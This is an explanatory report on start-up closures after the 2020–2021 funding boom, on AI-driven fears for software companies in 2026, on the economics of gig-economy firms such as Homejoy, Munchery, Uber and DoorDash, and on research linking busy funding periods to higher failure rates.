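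Many start-ups seem to be in this position. In *Orphaned startups*, Walker (2025) counted 2,052 companies that had raised a Series A between 2017 and 2021, had raised nothing since and were still open in July 2025. The data come from Carta, whose software records who owns shares in start-ups. Walker, who runs Carta's research team, divides the companies into those that became profitable and no longer needed investors, and "zombies" that survive by cutting costs. He does not say how many are in each group, and not all the companies sell software.

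These companies are hard to classify. By July 2025, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's five-year rule for dormant companies would have classed as failures all those on Walker's list that last raised money before July 2020, even the profitable ones. The rule works better for a dot-com that was losing money every month than for a business with steady subscriptions.

### The boom of 2020 and 2021

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Federal Reserve cut American interest rates to nearly zero. Pension funds and endowments could earn almost nothing on safe bonds, which made venture funds more attractive. Low rates also raise the present value of distant profits. At an interest rate of 1%, a profit of $100 million due in ten years is worth about $91 million today, while at 5% it is worth about $61 million. Venture investors demand much higher returns than these because of the risk, but the same principle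 applies to start-ups, since most of their hoped-for profits are many years away.

The pandemic also moved work, shopping and medical appointments online. SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2024) describes a surge of funding in 2021 for health care, remote work, e-commerce and software in general. Worldwide venture investment passed $600 billion that year, about twice the 2020 total. Investors put money into financial technology, insurance, property and ten-minute grocery delivery, so this boom spread across far more industries than the dot-com one.

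Investors in this period often cared more about growth than profit. Sach Chitnis, a partner at the venture firm Jump Capital, told Carta that many companies, especially in financial technology and insurance, had lost money on their customers while spending whatever it took to find more. This resembled the Get Big Fast strategy, although few of these markets had the network effects that might have justified it.

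The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had taken them above 5% by mid-2023. Share prices of listed software companies fell sharply in 2022, and very few start-ups could go public. Axios' *Startup shutdowns are on the rise* (2024) reports that, with so few exits, funds had little cash to return to their limited partners, who pressed them to be more selective. In the last quarter of 2023, start-ups on Carta raised over 1,000 fewer rounds than in the same quarter of 2021.

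Companies that had raised money at boom prices also risked losing value even if they grew quickly. Suppose investors in 2021 valued a software company with $2 million in annual revenue at $100 million, or 50 times its revenue. By 2023, it has tripled its revenue to $6 million, but investors now pay only ten times revenue, so the company is worth $60 million. It can now raise money only in a down round, meaning at a lower valuation than before.

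Many companies had to accept a down round, selling shares at a lower price than in their previous round. Down rounds made up 20% of the rounds with a set share price that American start-ups on Carta raised in 2024, twice the usual proportion, as Walker (2025) reported in *2024 Was the Best Year Ever for Down Rounds*. By the last quarter of 2025, that figure had fallen below 14%, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets*.

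### Carta's count of closures

In the first quarter of 2024, 254 start-ups that used Carta went out of business, 58% more than a year earlier. The number had risen 124% the year before, according to Carta's *Startup shutdowns continued to accelerate in Q1 2024* (2024). The table combines these figures with Carta's annual totals. The 2022 total comes from Walker's *543 Carta Startups Shut Down in 2023 More Than All of 2022* (2023). The other two totals come from a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *2025 Will Likely Be Another Brutal Year of Failed Startups, Data Suggests*, and cover only American companies. The first-quarter figures for 2022 and 2023 are calculated from the growth rates.

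| Year | Closures in the first quarter | Closures in the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 72 | 467 |
| 2023 | about 161 | 769 |
| 2024 | 254 | 966 |

If the quarterly and annual counts are comparable, the last three quarters of 2024 averaged about 237 closures each, slightly fewer than in the first quarter. Closures therefore seem to have levelled off during 2024, although the annual total rose by 26%. AngelList, an investment platform that also handles closures, recorded a larger percentage increase, from 233 in 2023 to 364 in 2024.

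Many of the companies that closed had raised little or no venture money. About half of those that closed in the first nine months of 2023 had never sold shares at a set price, and 90% of the rest had got no further than a Series A. Larger failures were becoming more common, though. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, closures rose by 102% among seed-stage companies, 61% among Series A companies and 133% among Series B companies. In the first two months of 2024, 61 companies that had each raised at least $5 million closed, more than in the whole of the previous quarter, according to *Startup Shutdowns Accelerated at the Start of 2024* (Walker, 2024).

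Companies outside software closed too. All Global News' *Startup Failure Rate 2025* reports that Pandion, a delivery company, shut down after raising about $125 million, and EasyKnock, a property company, closed after securing $455 million. Business software accounted for 32% of the closures Carta recorded in 2024, more than any other category. But Walker said that each industry's share of closures roughly matched its share of the original funding, so software companies do not seem to have failed unusually often.

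### Why the counts are not failure rates

Carta counts only its own customers, and it records a closure when a company closes its account and gives going out of business as the reason. Some companies leave without giving a reason, and Carta believes that many of these have closed too, so its count is too low. Carta's customer base was also growing, which would have raised the number of closures even if each company's chance of closing had stayed the same. But Carta says closures grew much faster than its customer base, so customer growth can explain only part of the increase.

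The age of the companies also matters. The boom created an unusually large group of start-ups, and by 2023 and 2024 many of them had reached the age at which young companies often close. Suppose 1,000 start-ups raise seed money in an ordinary year and 2,000 in a boom year, and 15% of each group close in their third year. Third-year closures would double from 150 to 300, although each start-up's chance of survival had not changed.

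In *Are Startups Facing an Extinction Event True or False*, Walker (2023) expected the percentage of start-ups failing to stay about the same over the next year, although closures of companies that had raised at least one round at a set price had risen from 39 in the second quarter of 2021 to 81 in the second quarter of 2023. Carta's totals can't be used to check whether he was right, because they don't track the same group of companies over time.

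Carta's figures are also too small to be a plausible failure rate. Carta says its data cover more than 50,000 start-ups and venture funds. Even if only half of these were start-ups, 966 closures would be less than 4% a year, compared with 14% for the dot-coms in Goldfarb and colleagues' sample. Missing closures probably explain much of the difference. The figures are more useful for showing when closures rose than how many start-ups failed.

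### The lag between the bust and the closures

Funding fell in 2022, but closures were still rising in 2024. Start-ups usually go two to three years between rounds, according to Carta, so many that raised money near the 2021 peak did not seek more until 2023 or 2024, when far fewer were getting funded.

Suppose a start-up raised $12 million at the beginning of November 2021 and was spending $500,000 a month more than it earned. It would have run out of money and closed after 24 months, at the end of October 2023. If it had halved its losses at the end of June 2022, it would still have had $8 million, enough to last another 32 months, until the end of February 2025, three years after the bust began.

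Chitnis said most of Jump Capital's difficult conversations with companies about changing course took place in 2022, and many of those companies later broke even and began investing in growth again. Cutting costs early therefore saved some companies and only delayed closure for others. It also kept some of the weakest companies out of the closure figures for the first couple of years.

SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, found that the companies it closed in the first half of 2026 had last raised money a median of 2.28 years, or about 27 months, before closing (*The H1 2026 Shutdown Report*, 2026). The median was the same a year earlier. A company that closed in February 2024 after the same delay would have last raised money in November 2021, near the top of the boom.

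The dot-coms ran out of money sooner after their boom than cloud software companies did after theirs. Webmergers' count of dot-com closures peaked in the first half of 2001, about a year after share prices. Many dot-coms had spent heavily because they expected an early IPO, while software companies after 2022 had subscription revenue to help cover their costs.

### Larger companies among the closures

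The lag should be longer for companies that had raised more money, and SimpleClosure's *State of Startup Shutdowns* (2025) appears to show this. The seed-stage companies that closed were typically three to five years old, the Series A companies were about seven on average, and those that had reached a Series B or beyond were nearly ten. Series A companies rose from about 6% of the closures SimpleClosure handled in 2024 to about 14% in 2025, and most of them were founded between 2017 and 2019.

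These percentages are shares of all closures, so they do not give a Series A company's chance of closing. SimpleClosure's press release, published by Business Wire, obscured this by announcing that Series A shutdowns had increased 2.5 times. The number of Series A closures would have grown as much as their share only if the total number of closures had stayed the same. SimpleClosure did warn that the smaller share of early-stage closures did not mean that fewer early-stage companies were failing.

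Like Carta, SimpleClosure counts only its own customers, but its sample is even more selective because the hundreds of closures in its 2025 report are all of companies that chose to pay for help. A founder with no money left may just stop filing paperwork, while a Series A company is more likely to have investors who insist on closing it properly. The share of larger companies could also have risen partly because more of them had heard of SimpleClosure. The share then fell from 14% in the first half of 2025 to 11.2% in the first half of 2026.

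The same selection probably affects the reasons founders gave, because founders who close while they still have cash are the ones most able to hire a company to handle the shutdown. Among companies that gave SimpleClosure a reason in the first half of 2026, 28.1% said they had run short of money, and 27.6% cited a personal decision, conflict or burnout.

SimpleClosure also reports that 24% of companies that raised at least $1 million in seed money in 2023 had got beyond the seed stage, compared with 55% or more historically. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because companies seeded in 2023 had at most three and a half years to raise another round. But many were already past the usual gap of two to three years between rounds, and some had probably missed their best chance to raise one.

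### Software companies and AI in 2026

Funding had recovered by 2025, but fewer companies were getting it. Start-ups on Carta raised $119.5 billion that year, 58% more than in 2023. They raised it in 4,859 rounds, the fewest in at least six years and 41% below the 2021 peak. Among young companies, investment in seed, Series A and Series B rounds rose by 57% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the number of rounds rose by only 2%, according to Walker (2026) in *More money, fewer startups*.

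Companies selling subscription software raised about $24 billion on Carta in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as a year earlier, according to early figures in *Carta Data Minute* by Walker and Neville (2026). Over the same period, seed funding across all industries fell from $6.5 billion to $3.8 billion, so new companies of every kind found it harder to start.

By then, investors had begun to fear that customers would use AI to write their own programs instead of paying for subscriptions, a worry the press called the "SaaSpocalypse". AI could also reduce what customers pay for software they keep, because many subscriptions charge for each employee who uses the program. A company that pays $100 a month for each of 100 customer-service workers spends $120,000 a year. If AI agents take over half the work and the company keeps only 50 of those workers, the bill drops to $60,000.

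Share prices swung widely as investors tried to judge this risk. Software valuations plunged in the spring of 2026. In August, Henriques (2026) argued in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that investors had panicked and driven down the shares of companies that were doing well, including Salesforce. By early October, American software shares had reached their highest level of the year, as Sunil (2026) reported in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*.

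Software shares fell again in November. On November 5, the companies that investors had considered AI's winners fell the most, including the data-analysis company Palantir, which lost 10%. The shares that had done badly earlier in the year hardly moved, according to Moadel (2026) in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*. If investors had simply feared that AI would replace software, the weaker companies should have fallen more. That fear returned later in the month. Salesforce lost 16% in a week, and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office tasks and technical support, had fallen almost 43% since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

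The risk probably depends on how hard a product is to replace. In *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, Selland (2026) expects AI to threaten personal productivity software first, because one person can decide to switch and loses little by switching. Systems that hold a large company's records, such as Salesforce, are safer for now but may lose tasks to AI one at a time. The difficulty of switching is also why so many software companies survived earlier.

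A large company that still collects subscriptions stays open when its share price falls. Start-ups are more exposed because investors may refuse to fund the next round long before customers leave. SimpleClosure's founder, Dori Yona, said that software start-ups not built around AI were finding it very hard to raise money, and that some founders preferred to shut down and start again.

SimpleClosure regards the closures it handled as evidence that the SaaSpocalypse has begun. Business software companies made up 27.3% of them in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the share of AI companies and far above the 7.7% in its 2025 report. The jump is so large and sudden that much of it probably comes from a change in how the firm categorized companies. Business software companies also made up 32% of the 2024 closures in Carta's data, but they did not fail disproportionately often. The median software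 company that SimpleClosure closed was founded in 2022 and was less than four years old, an age at which start-ups commonly fail anyway.

Older software start-ups more often faced a long wait for a buyer. Thousands founded before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 were still looking for an exit in mid-2026, many holding out for the valuations of 2020 and 2021, according to Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026). Isabelle Freidheim of the investment firm Athena Capital said most were profitable but growing too slowly to interest venture investors. Buyers acquired 421 start-ups on Carta in the first half of 2026, the most in any first half on record, but they paid the best prices for companies growing quickly with AI.

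## The gig economy, 2009 to 2023

A gig economy company has to pay somebody for every order, whereas a cloud software company can serve one more customer at almost no cost. The gig company's app matches customers with workers, usually independent contractors paid by the task, and the company keeps part of the price. Uber, founded in March 2009, did this for car journeys. By the end of 2014, investors valued it at $40 billion, and Fortune (2014) listed an Uber for laundry, one for massages and one for alcohol.

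Venture funds put more than $4 billion into such services in 2014, according to *What the HomeJoy Failure Tells Us About the Future* (Madden, 2015). Some of the companies were app start-ups like those that ran into the Series A crunch, but they needed far more money than a photo-sharing app because they had to recruit workers and win customers city by city.

### Why investors expected to copy Uber

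Uber seemed able to expand cheaply because it owned no cars and employed no drivers. It also had a network effect within each city. More drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted more passengers, which gave drivers more work. Cleaning, laundry, and meal and parcel delivery also had customers who disliked making phone calls and workers with spare hours, so an app looked just as useful for those services.

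These businesses were easy to start, so many people started them. The journalist Alexis Madrigal later found eight on-demand doctor services, six alcohol-delivery companies and five laundry services in the United States alone. Each company had to charge customers less and pay workers more to grow faster than its rivals, and it used venture money to cover the difference.

Car journeys were an unusually good market for gig apps. Chen points out in *Why “Uber for X” startups failed* that recruiting a driver often cost more than $300, but passengers wanted rides all day. Suppose an app keeps $4 from each ride and a driver completes 15 rides a day. The app recovers $300 in five days. If a massage app also spends $300 on each recruit, but keeps $20 per massage and can offer each worker only three massages a week, it takes five weeks to recover the money. The worker may have left by then because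 three massages a week don't provide enough to live on.

According to an earlier article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Uber-Style Servant Economy*, people order food often, but the orders leave little profit. The investor Hunter Walk called low-value services that people rarely bought "a trap".

### One order, with and without repeat customers

Home cleaning shows how the losses build up. The figures below are invented, but the prices are close to those of Homejoy, an American cleaning start-up. A new customer gets the first clean for $20, and the cleaner still receives the full rate.

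| | First clean | Each later clean |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $20 | $80 |
| Cleaner receives | $60 | $60 |
| Card fees, insurance and customer service | $5 | $5 |
| Advertising to win the customer | $30 | $0 |
| **Company's profit or loss** | **–$75** | **+$15** |

The company needs five full-price cleans to recover the $75, so the result depends on how many customers come back. Suppose it wins 100 customers, 25 book again in the second month, and the number falls steadily to 10 by the seventh. That makes 105 later cleans, which earn $1,575. Winning the customers cost $7,500, so the company has lost $5,925, or about $59 per customer.

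Growth makes this worse because every new customer adds to the loss. If the cleaning company wins 1,000 customers a month, it eventually loses about $59,000 on each month's group, and if it wins 10,000, it loses about $590,000. Webvan could have spread the cost of its mostly idle warehouses over more orders, but the cleaning company has no warehouse costs to spread.

Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 customers stay for a year and book 11 more cleans each. Those cleans earn $8,250, and the company makes $750 profit on the group. It would still report growing losses while it expanded, because it spends $75 on each customer in the first month and earns the money back over the rest of the year. An investor who saw only the total loss could not tell the good business from the bad one.

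The way to tell them apart is to track each month's new customers as a separate group. AVC's *Growth vs Retention* (2015), a venture investor's blog post, advises founders who are raising money to focus on how many customers in each group remain after 90 days, especially when the company pays to acquire them.

### Homejoy

The siblings Adora and Aaron Cheung founded Homejoy in 2012. In June 2013, Paul Graham of the accelerator Y Combinator posted its growth chart and wrote that, as far as he knew, no company he had funded had grown faster. In a blog post that quotes Graham, Ou compares Homejoy's discounts to selling dollars for fifty cents. At one point the company operated in more than 30 cities, including London and Berlin. Accounts of how much it raised range from $40 million to $66 million.

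*Homejoy*, a student analysis from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, collects figures from press investigations of the cleaning start-up's failure. Homejoy sold first cleans for $19 when an ordinary cleaning company charged at least $85 for two and a half hours. Three-quarters of its bookings came from discounts. A quarter of its customers were still booking after a month, and less than a tenth after half a year. The retention figures are an outside firm's estimates and may be somewhat off, but former employees also blamed poor retention for the failure.

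Many people who wanted a Homejoy cleaning for $19 did not want one at the full price of $25 to $35 an hour. Quality also varied, partly because Homejoy could not train cleaners without treating them more like employees. A fault in its scheduling software left cleaners too little time to travel between homes, so they arrived late.

Homejoy could also lose customers who were happy with the service. In the invented example, the customer pays $80 and the cleaner gets $60. If they deal directly with each other and agree on $70, both are $10 better off, and the company that spent $75 to introduce them earns nothing more. People who have found a good cleaner want the same one next week, whereas Uber passengers rarely make such deals with drivers because they want whichever car is nearest.

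Adora Cheung gave a different explanation for the closure, calling four lawsuits over whether Homejoy's cleaners were really employees the "deciding factor" (The Next Web, 2015). In a class action filed in March 2015, a cleaner argued that Homejoy had wrongly denied its workers overtime pay and reimbursement for expenses. No court had ruled on the claim when Homejoy announced its closure that July (California Center for Jobs and the Economy, *Homejoy Shuts Down Amid Lawsuit Over Worker Misclassification*).

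The lawsuits frightened investors because employees cost more than contractors. If taxes, insurance and expenses added 20% to the $60 that the cleaner receives, the profit on each later clean would drop from $15 to $3, and the loss on the first would rise to $87. The company would need 29 later cleans to break even on a customer, instead of five. The risk also grew days before the closure, when the US Department of Labor issued guidance that took a very broad view of who counts as an employee, according to The American Prospect (2015).

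Splinter's *'Don't blame lawsuits for Homejoy's death,' says lawyer who sued it* reports that Shannon Liss-Riordan, a lawyer who had sued the company, rejected the idea that lawsuits had killed it. Liss-Riordan had an interest in saying so, as Cheung did in blaming the lawsuits. The retention figures support Liss-Riordan's view, since Homejoy was losing most of its customers within a month while its cleaners were still contractors. Cheung also said it had turned down some investment because the amounts were too small. The lawsuits probably determined when Homejoy closed, but a company with loyal customers would have had a better chance of raising money despite them.

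### Munchery

Munchery, founded in San Francisco in 2010, cooked meals in its own kitchens and delivered them. It raised more than $125 million, and investors valued it at $300 million at its peak, according to Fortune (2019).

Munchery cooked its own food, which gave it costs that a cleaning app didn't have. It had to pay for rent, equipment and cooks however many meals it sold, and meals that nobody ordered went to waste. A restaurant-delivery app such as DoorDash leaves these costs to the restaurants, and it can offer hundreds of menus, while Munchery had only its own.

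Munchery changed its plans several times. In 2015 it added meal kits, boxes of ingredients for customers to cook themselves. It also expanded to New York and Los Angeles, but in 2018 it laid off 30% of its staff and withdrew to the San Francisco area. Restaurant Dive describes a subscription that gave customers 20% off meals for $8.95 a month. Once a customer ordered more than $44.75 of meals a month at full price, the discount exceeded the fee, so the offer cost Munchery the most on its best customers unless it led them to order much more.

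Munchery closed in January 2019. In its bankruptcy filing, the company blamed aggressive expansion, difficulty attracting new customers and increased competition, according to *Meal Delivery Startup Munchery Files for Bankruptcy* (Marinova, 2019). It owed $28.5 million to secured lenders and another $6 million to unsecured creditors. Half of the unsecured debt was owed to 230 suppliers and half to thousands of customers with unused gift cards.

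Those suppliers were owed an average of about $13,000. Lenore Estrada, who owns a bakery in San Francisco, was owed more than $20,000 and learned of the closure from an email to customers, according to KQED. Shareholders are paid after all creditors, so Munchery's investors probably lost everything.

Other companies that cooked and delivered their own meals did no better. Sprig, also based in San Francisco, closed in 2017 after raising nearly $57 million, as Digiday's *‘They need to solve a problem’* reports.

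### How many "Uber for X" companies survived

In March 2019, ten years after Uber's founding, Madrigal published a count of 105 American companies similar to Uber in *The Atlantic*. He gathered them from existing lists, the start-up database Crunchbase and old news coverage, and described the result as a large but incomplete sample. Nextgov's *The Servant Economy* (2019) reprints part of the article. The amounts in the table are calculated from the funding he recorded for 84 of the companies.

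| Outcome by March 2019 | Companies | Money raised | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued at more than $1 billion | 4 | $4.3 billion | 58% |
| Otherwise still operating | 53 | $2.5 billion | 34% |
| Acquired | 19 | $0.26 billion | 4% |
| Closed | 28 | $0.32 billion | 4% |

The published outcomes add up to 104, one short of the total. About 54% of the companies were still independent, and 72% had survived, counting those that were acquired. Most had started between 2012 and 2014, so they were five to seven years old. By comparison, about 51% of ordinary American businesses survive five years, counting acquired ones that keep operating.

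The 72% figure is too high. A company that closed before any journalist or database recorded it could not be in the sample, and some of the acquired companies did not last. Madrigal classed the meal companies SpoonRocket and Maple as acquired, although both had stopped delivering meals to their American customers.

The 28 closed companies had raised only 4% of the money. Most were small, and 15 had no recorded funding amount. Munchery and Homejoy together had raised well over half of that 4%. Most of the money was in companies whose fate was still unknown, so it was very early to judge the investors' results.

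Nobody seems to have repeated Madrigal's count. The four companies in it valued at more than $1 billion were DoorDash, Instacart, Grubhub and Postmates, which were all delivery businesses. DoorDash and Instacart went public, and Uber bought Postmates in 2020. The European company Just Eat Takeaway bought Grubhub in 2021 for $7.3 billion and agreed to sell it three years later for $650 million. The bulk-goods retailer Boxed, which was still operating at the time of the count, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. It had raised $244 million by the time Madrigal counted, three-quarters as much as the total for the 28 companies that had already closed.

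### SoftBank and the return of the subsidies

Investors had started to lose interest well before 2019. In the last quarter of 2015, they made only 34 investments in on-demand start-ups, the fewest in two years and just over half the previous quarter's number, according to Fortune (2016). Companies had to earn more from each order, and Instacart, which delivers groceries, raised its prices by 50% that December.

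The pressure did not last. In 2017, the Japanese technology group SoftBank opened its Vision Fund with nearly $100 billion, much of it from Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi. The fund was more than twice as large as all venture investment worldwide in 2009. In early 2018, SoftBank bought about 15% of Uber, led a $535 million round for DoorDash and put $300 million into Wag, a dog-walking app.

A fund of that size changes how long a price war can last. Suppose two delivery companies each lose $10 million a month on discounts and have $60 million in the bank. Both have to raise prices within six months. If one then receives another $500 million, it can keep its discounts for more than four years. Its rival can match the discounts until it runs out of money, raise prices and lose customers, or find an equally rich investor.

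By the end of 2018, Instacart had raised $600 million at a valuation of $7.6 billion and Lyft's valuation had reached $15.1 billion, according to Fortune (2018). DoorDash's valuation nearly tripled in a few months. SoftBank was the largest shareholder in both DoorDash and Uber, whose Uber Eats service competed with DoorDash for the same diners.

Gig companies spent these sums quickly. DoorDash lost $667 million in 2019, so the $535 million from its 2018 round would have covered less than ten months of losses at that rate. The company raised about $2.5 billion in total before its IPO.

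SoftBank's results varied widely. It had invested roughly $700 million in DoorDash, and its stake was worth more than $10 billion after the first day of trading in December 2020. It gave up on Wag less than two years after investing and sold its shares back to the company. Wag's main rival, Rover, had raised a similar total from other investors and did much better, so a large investment did not guarantee that a company would win its market. Dog owners can also hire a walker they trust directly, as people can with a good cleaner.

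### Uber and Lyft after their IPOs

Lyft went public in March 2019 at $72 a share and Uber in May at $45. Uber's shares fell below the IPO price on the first day of trading, and Lyft's on the second. By the end of the year, Uber was about a third below its IPO price and Lyft 40% below. That autumn, the office-rental company WeWork, another of SoftBank's largest investments, had to cancel its IPO because investors were put off by its losses. Companies that lost money on every customer could no longer rely on finding another rich fund to finance their losses.

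The table gives each company's net profit or loss in billions of dollars. The DoorDash figures come from Business of Apps, and the others from the companies' annual results.

| Year | Uber | Lyft | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | –8.5 | –2.6 | –0.67 |
| 2020 | –6.8 | –1.8 | –0.46 |
| 2021 | –0.5 | –1.0 | –0.47 |
| 2022 | –9.1 | –1.6 | –1.37 |
| 2023 | +1.9 | –0.3 | –0.56 |
| 2024 | +9.9 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

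Uber's net profits and losses exaggerate the swings in its business, because they include items such as changes in the value of its stakes in other companies. Those changes caused most of the loss in 2022, and a one-off tax benefit accounts for most of the profit in 2024. Operating profit excludes such items, so it is a better guide to how the business is doing. Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, fourteen years after its founding.

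Uber became profitable by spending less and charging more. During the pandemic, it cut about a quarter of its staff and gave up its expensive attempt to build self-driving cars. Fares rose as the discounts disappeared. Unlike Lyft, Uber also had a delivery business to rely on when people stopped travelling. At the end of 2023, Uber's shares stood about a third above their IPO price, while Lyft's were almost 80% below theirs.

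Uber still earns little per trip. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on 4.1 billion trips, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That is 34 cents a trip, out of the roughly $14.60 that customers paid on average. Few of the companies that copied Uber could have survived on that margin, because they had far fewer orders.

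### How DoorDash became profitable

When DoorDash prepared to go public, it published a breakdown of an average 2019 order. The customer paid $32.90, of which the restaurant received $20.10, the courier $7.90 and DoorDash $4.90, Hedgeye reports. DoorDash's revenue that year averaged less, $3.37 for each of its 263 million orders, partly because the company deducts refunds and credits. After all expenses, including advertising and staff, it lost $2.54 an order.

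The pandemic then closed restaurant dining rooms. DoorDash's revenue more than tripled in the first nine months of 2020, to $1.92 billion. It made a profit in one quarter, at the height of the lockdowns, but lost money over the nine months as a whole (Fortune, 2020). The research firm New Constructs (2020) asked when DoorDash would ever be consistently profitable if it wasn't in perhaps the best conditions food delivery would ever have. DoorDash lost another $2.4 billion between 2021 and 2023 before making its first annual profit.

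But its customers behaved very differently from Homejoy's. The venture firm Meritech Capital found in the IPO documents that the customers who joined in each year since 2016 had, as a group, spent more every year than the year before. Some must have stopped ordering, but the rest ordered enough to make up for them. When customers stay like this, a company can spend heavily to win them and earn the money back later.

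DoorDash also had fewer rivals than most of the companies that copied Uber. By late 2020, it had 50% of the American market, Uber Eats had 26%, Grubhub 16% and Postmates 7%, according to Sherwood News' *DoorDash drops juicy details pre-IPO and reveals its biggest ambition* (2020). After Uber bought Postmates, three companies held nearly the whole market and had less need to compete through discounts.

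Scale seems to have mattered more to DoorDash's profit than higher charges. Its revenue rose only from 11% of what customers spent in 2019 to 13% in 2024, while the total they spent grew tenfold, to $80.1 billion. That growth spread the cost of engineers and office staff over many more orders. Charges may have risen faster in some places. The labour group Working Washington's *Fee report* found that DoorDash kept $10.03 an order after paying the courier in a sample of Seattle orders from April 2024, but one city is weak evidence about the whole country. Even after this growth, DoorDash's profit in 2024 was about 15 cents for every $100 that customers spent.

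The profit also depends on couriers remaining contractors. DoorDash's IPO documents listed 18 group lawsuits over the issue, and the company had agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to settle claims in California and Massachusetts. Late that year, California passed a law that would have made many such workers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others then spent around $200 million on a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt their drivers and couriers, and voters approved it in November 2020. Homejoy, which had far less money, had faced the same legal question.

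### Groceries in ten minutes

As DoorDash was preparing its IPO, investors began to pay for a new round of subsidies, this time for groceries delivered in ten to fifteen minutes. Lockdowns had got people used to ordering food online, and interest rates near zero had made venture money plentiful. The delivery companies rented small warehouses in city neighbourhoods, stocked them with a couple of thousand products and sent riders out by bicycle. They offered new customers generous vouchers.

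| Company | Started | Valuation in the boom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Berlin, 2020 | About $3 billion, late 2021 | Getir bought it in December 2022 for a reported $1.2 billion |
| Getir | Istanbul, 2015 | $11.8 billion, March 2022 | Valued at $2.5 billion in September 2023, and withdrew its rapid delivery service to Turkey in 2024 |
| Jokr | New York, 2021 | $1.2 billion, December 2021 | Left Europe and the United States in 2022 and continued in Latin America |

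Gorillas passed a valuation of $1 billion within a year of its launch. Like Webvan, rapid-delivery companies such as Gorillas had to pay for warehouses before they had enough orders to use them fully, and like Homejoy, they paid people to try the service. Delivering in ten minutes added another cost, because riders had to be waiting when an order arrived and couldn't hold it until a second order came in going the same way. Gorillas employed its riders, so it paid them for the time they spent waiting.

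Suppose a customer orders €25 of groceries. The company makes €6.25 on the goods and charges €1.80 for delivery, a total of €8.05. Packing the order costs €2. If a rider costs €15 and makes two and a half deliveries an hour, each delivery costs €6, which leaves 5 cents towards the warehouse rent. In a quieter district, where the rider makes only one and a half deliveries an hour, each delivery costs €10 and the company loses €3.95 before paying any rent.

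More orders in the same streets would help, because riders would spend less time waiting. But investors rewarded expansion, so the companies kept opening in new cities, where they had few customers and strong rivals. By 2022, New York had half a dozen such services, some delivering to the same blocks. Even in the busier district, a company would need 200 orders to recover the cost of a €10 voucher for a new customer, without counting rent.

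When interest rates rose in 2022, grocery delivery companies couldn't raise enough money to keep operating at a loss. They cut staff, left countries and bought each other. Getir's purchase of Gorillas removed a competitor but did not make the orders profitable. Five months after taking over FreshDirect, Getir was closing its own service in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands.

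Tech.eu's *6 startups transforming on-demand services* (2024) contrasts Getir and Gorillas with Picnic, a Dutch online grocer that raised €355 million in 2024. Picnic's customers choose a delivery time in advance, so a van can serve a whole neighbourhood in one trip. If a driver and van cost €30 an hour and make ten deliveries an hour, each delivery costs €3, half the cost of a delivery by the Gorillas-style rider in a busy district.

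## Why start-ups funded in booms fail more often

A boom produces more failures partly because it produces more start-ups, but each start-up also seems more likely to fail. Dot-coms launched in 2000, for example, did worse than earlier ones. However, the dot-com boom was a single wave with its own technology and crash, so it cannot show whether booms in general have this effect.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for the effect in 12,285 start-ups first funded from 1985 to 2004, the same sample in which they found the 27% bankruptcy rate.

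### Busy and quiet quarters

A hot market is a period in which unusually many start-ups receive their first funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf divided the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004 into three periods, ending in 1990, 1997 and 2004, and counted the first fundings in each quarter. They called a quarter busy if its count was above the median for its period. If they had used a single median for all 80 quarters, most of the busy ones would have fallen near the end, because the venture industry was growing.

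| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups first funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Reached an IPO | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent, companies with an IPO | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups funded in busy quarters might have failed more often for unrelated reasons, such as being in riskier industries. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how a start-up's chance of going bankrupt changed with the number of others that received their first funding in the same quarter. They compared start-ups from the same industry and period, and adjusted for age, location, number of investors and the size of the first round.

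Each doubling in the number of start-ups funded was associated with a rise of about 9.5 percentage points in the chance of bankruptcy. A start-up funded in a relatively quiet three-month period (the 25th percentile of activity) had a 20% chance of failing, compared with 35% for one funded in a relatively busy period (the 75th percentile).

Much of this effect comes from the dot-com boom. Among companies first funded outside 1998 to 2000, a doubling raised the chance of failure by only about 4 percentage points. That is still more than chance would easily explain, but the jump from 20% to 35% probably overstates the effect of an ordinary boom.

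The gap may also look wider than it is because bankruptcies were counted only until the end of 2010. In the last period, most of the quiet quarters presumably came after the crash, so companies first funded in those quarters had less time to go bankrupt before the count ended. A company first funded in early 2003 had less than eight years, while one first funded in early 2000 had almost eleven.

### What 100 companies return at each failure rate

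Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. If 35 fail instead of 20, as in the busy quarter, the investor has 65 survivors rather than 80. The average survivor then has to return 23% more to bring in the same total.

Most of a fund's returns come from a few winners, however, so the effect of the extra failures depends on which companies they replace. In the table, each company that neither fails nor wins returns the investor's $1 million, and each portfolio returns $262 million in total.

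| | Quiet quarter | Busy quarter, as many winners | Busy quarter, fewer winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that return nothing | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Companies that return $1 million | 67 | 52 | 55 |
| Winners | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| **Needed from each winner** | **$15 million** | **$16.2 million** | **$20.7 million** |

If all 15 extra failures would otherwise have been mediocre companies, each winner has to return only 8% more. If the number of winners also drops from 13 to 10, as the number of IPOs did in the real sample, each winner has to return 38% more.

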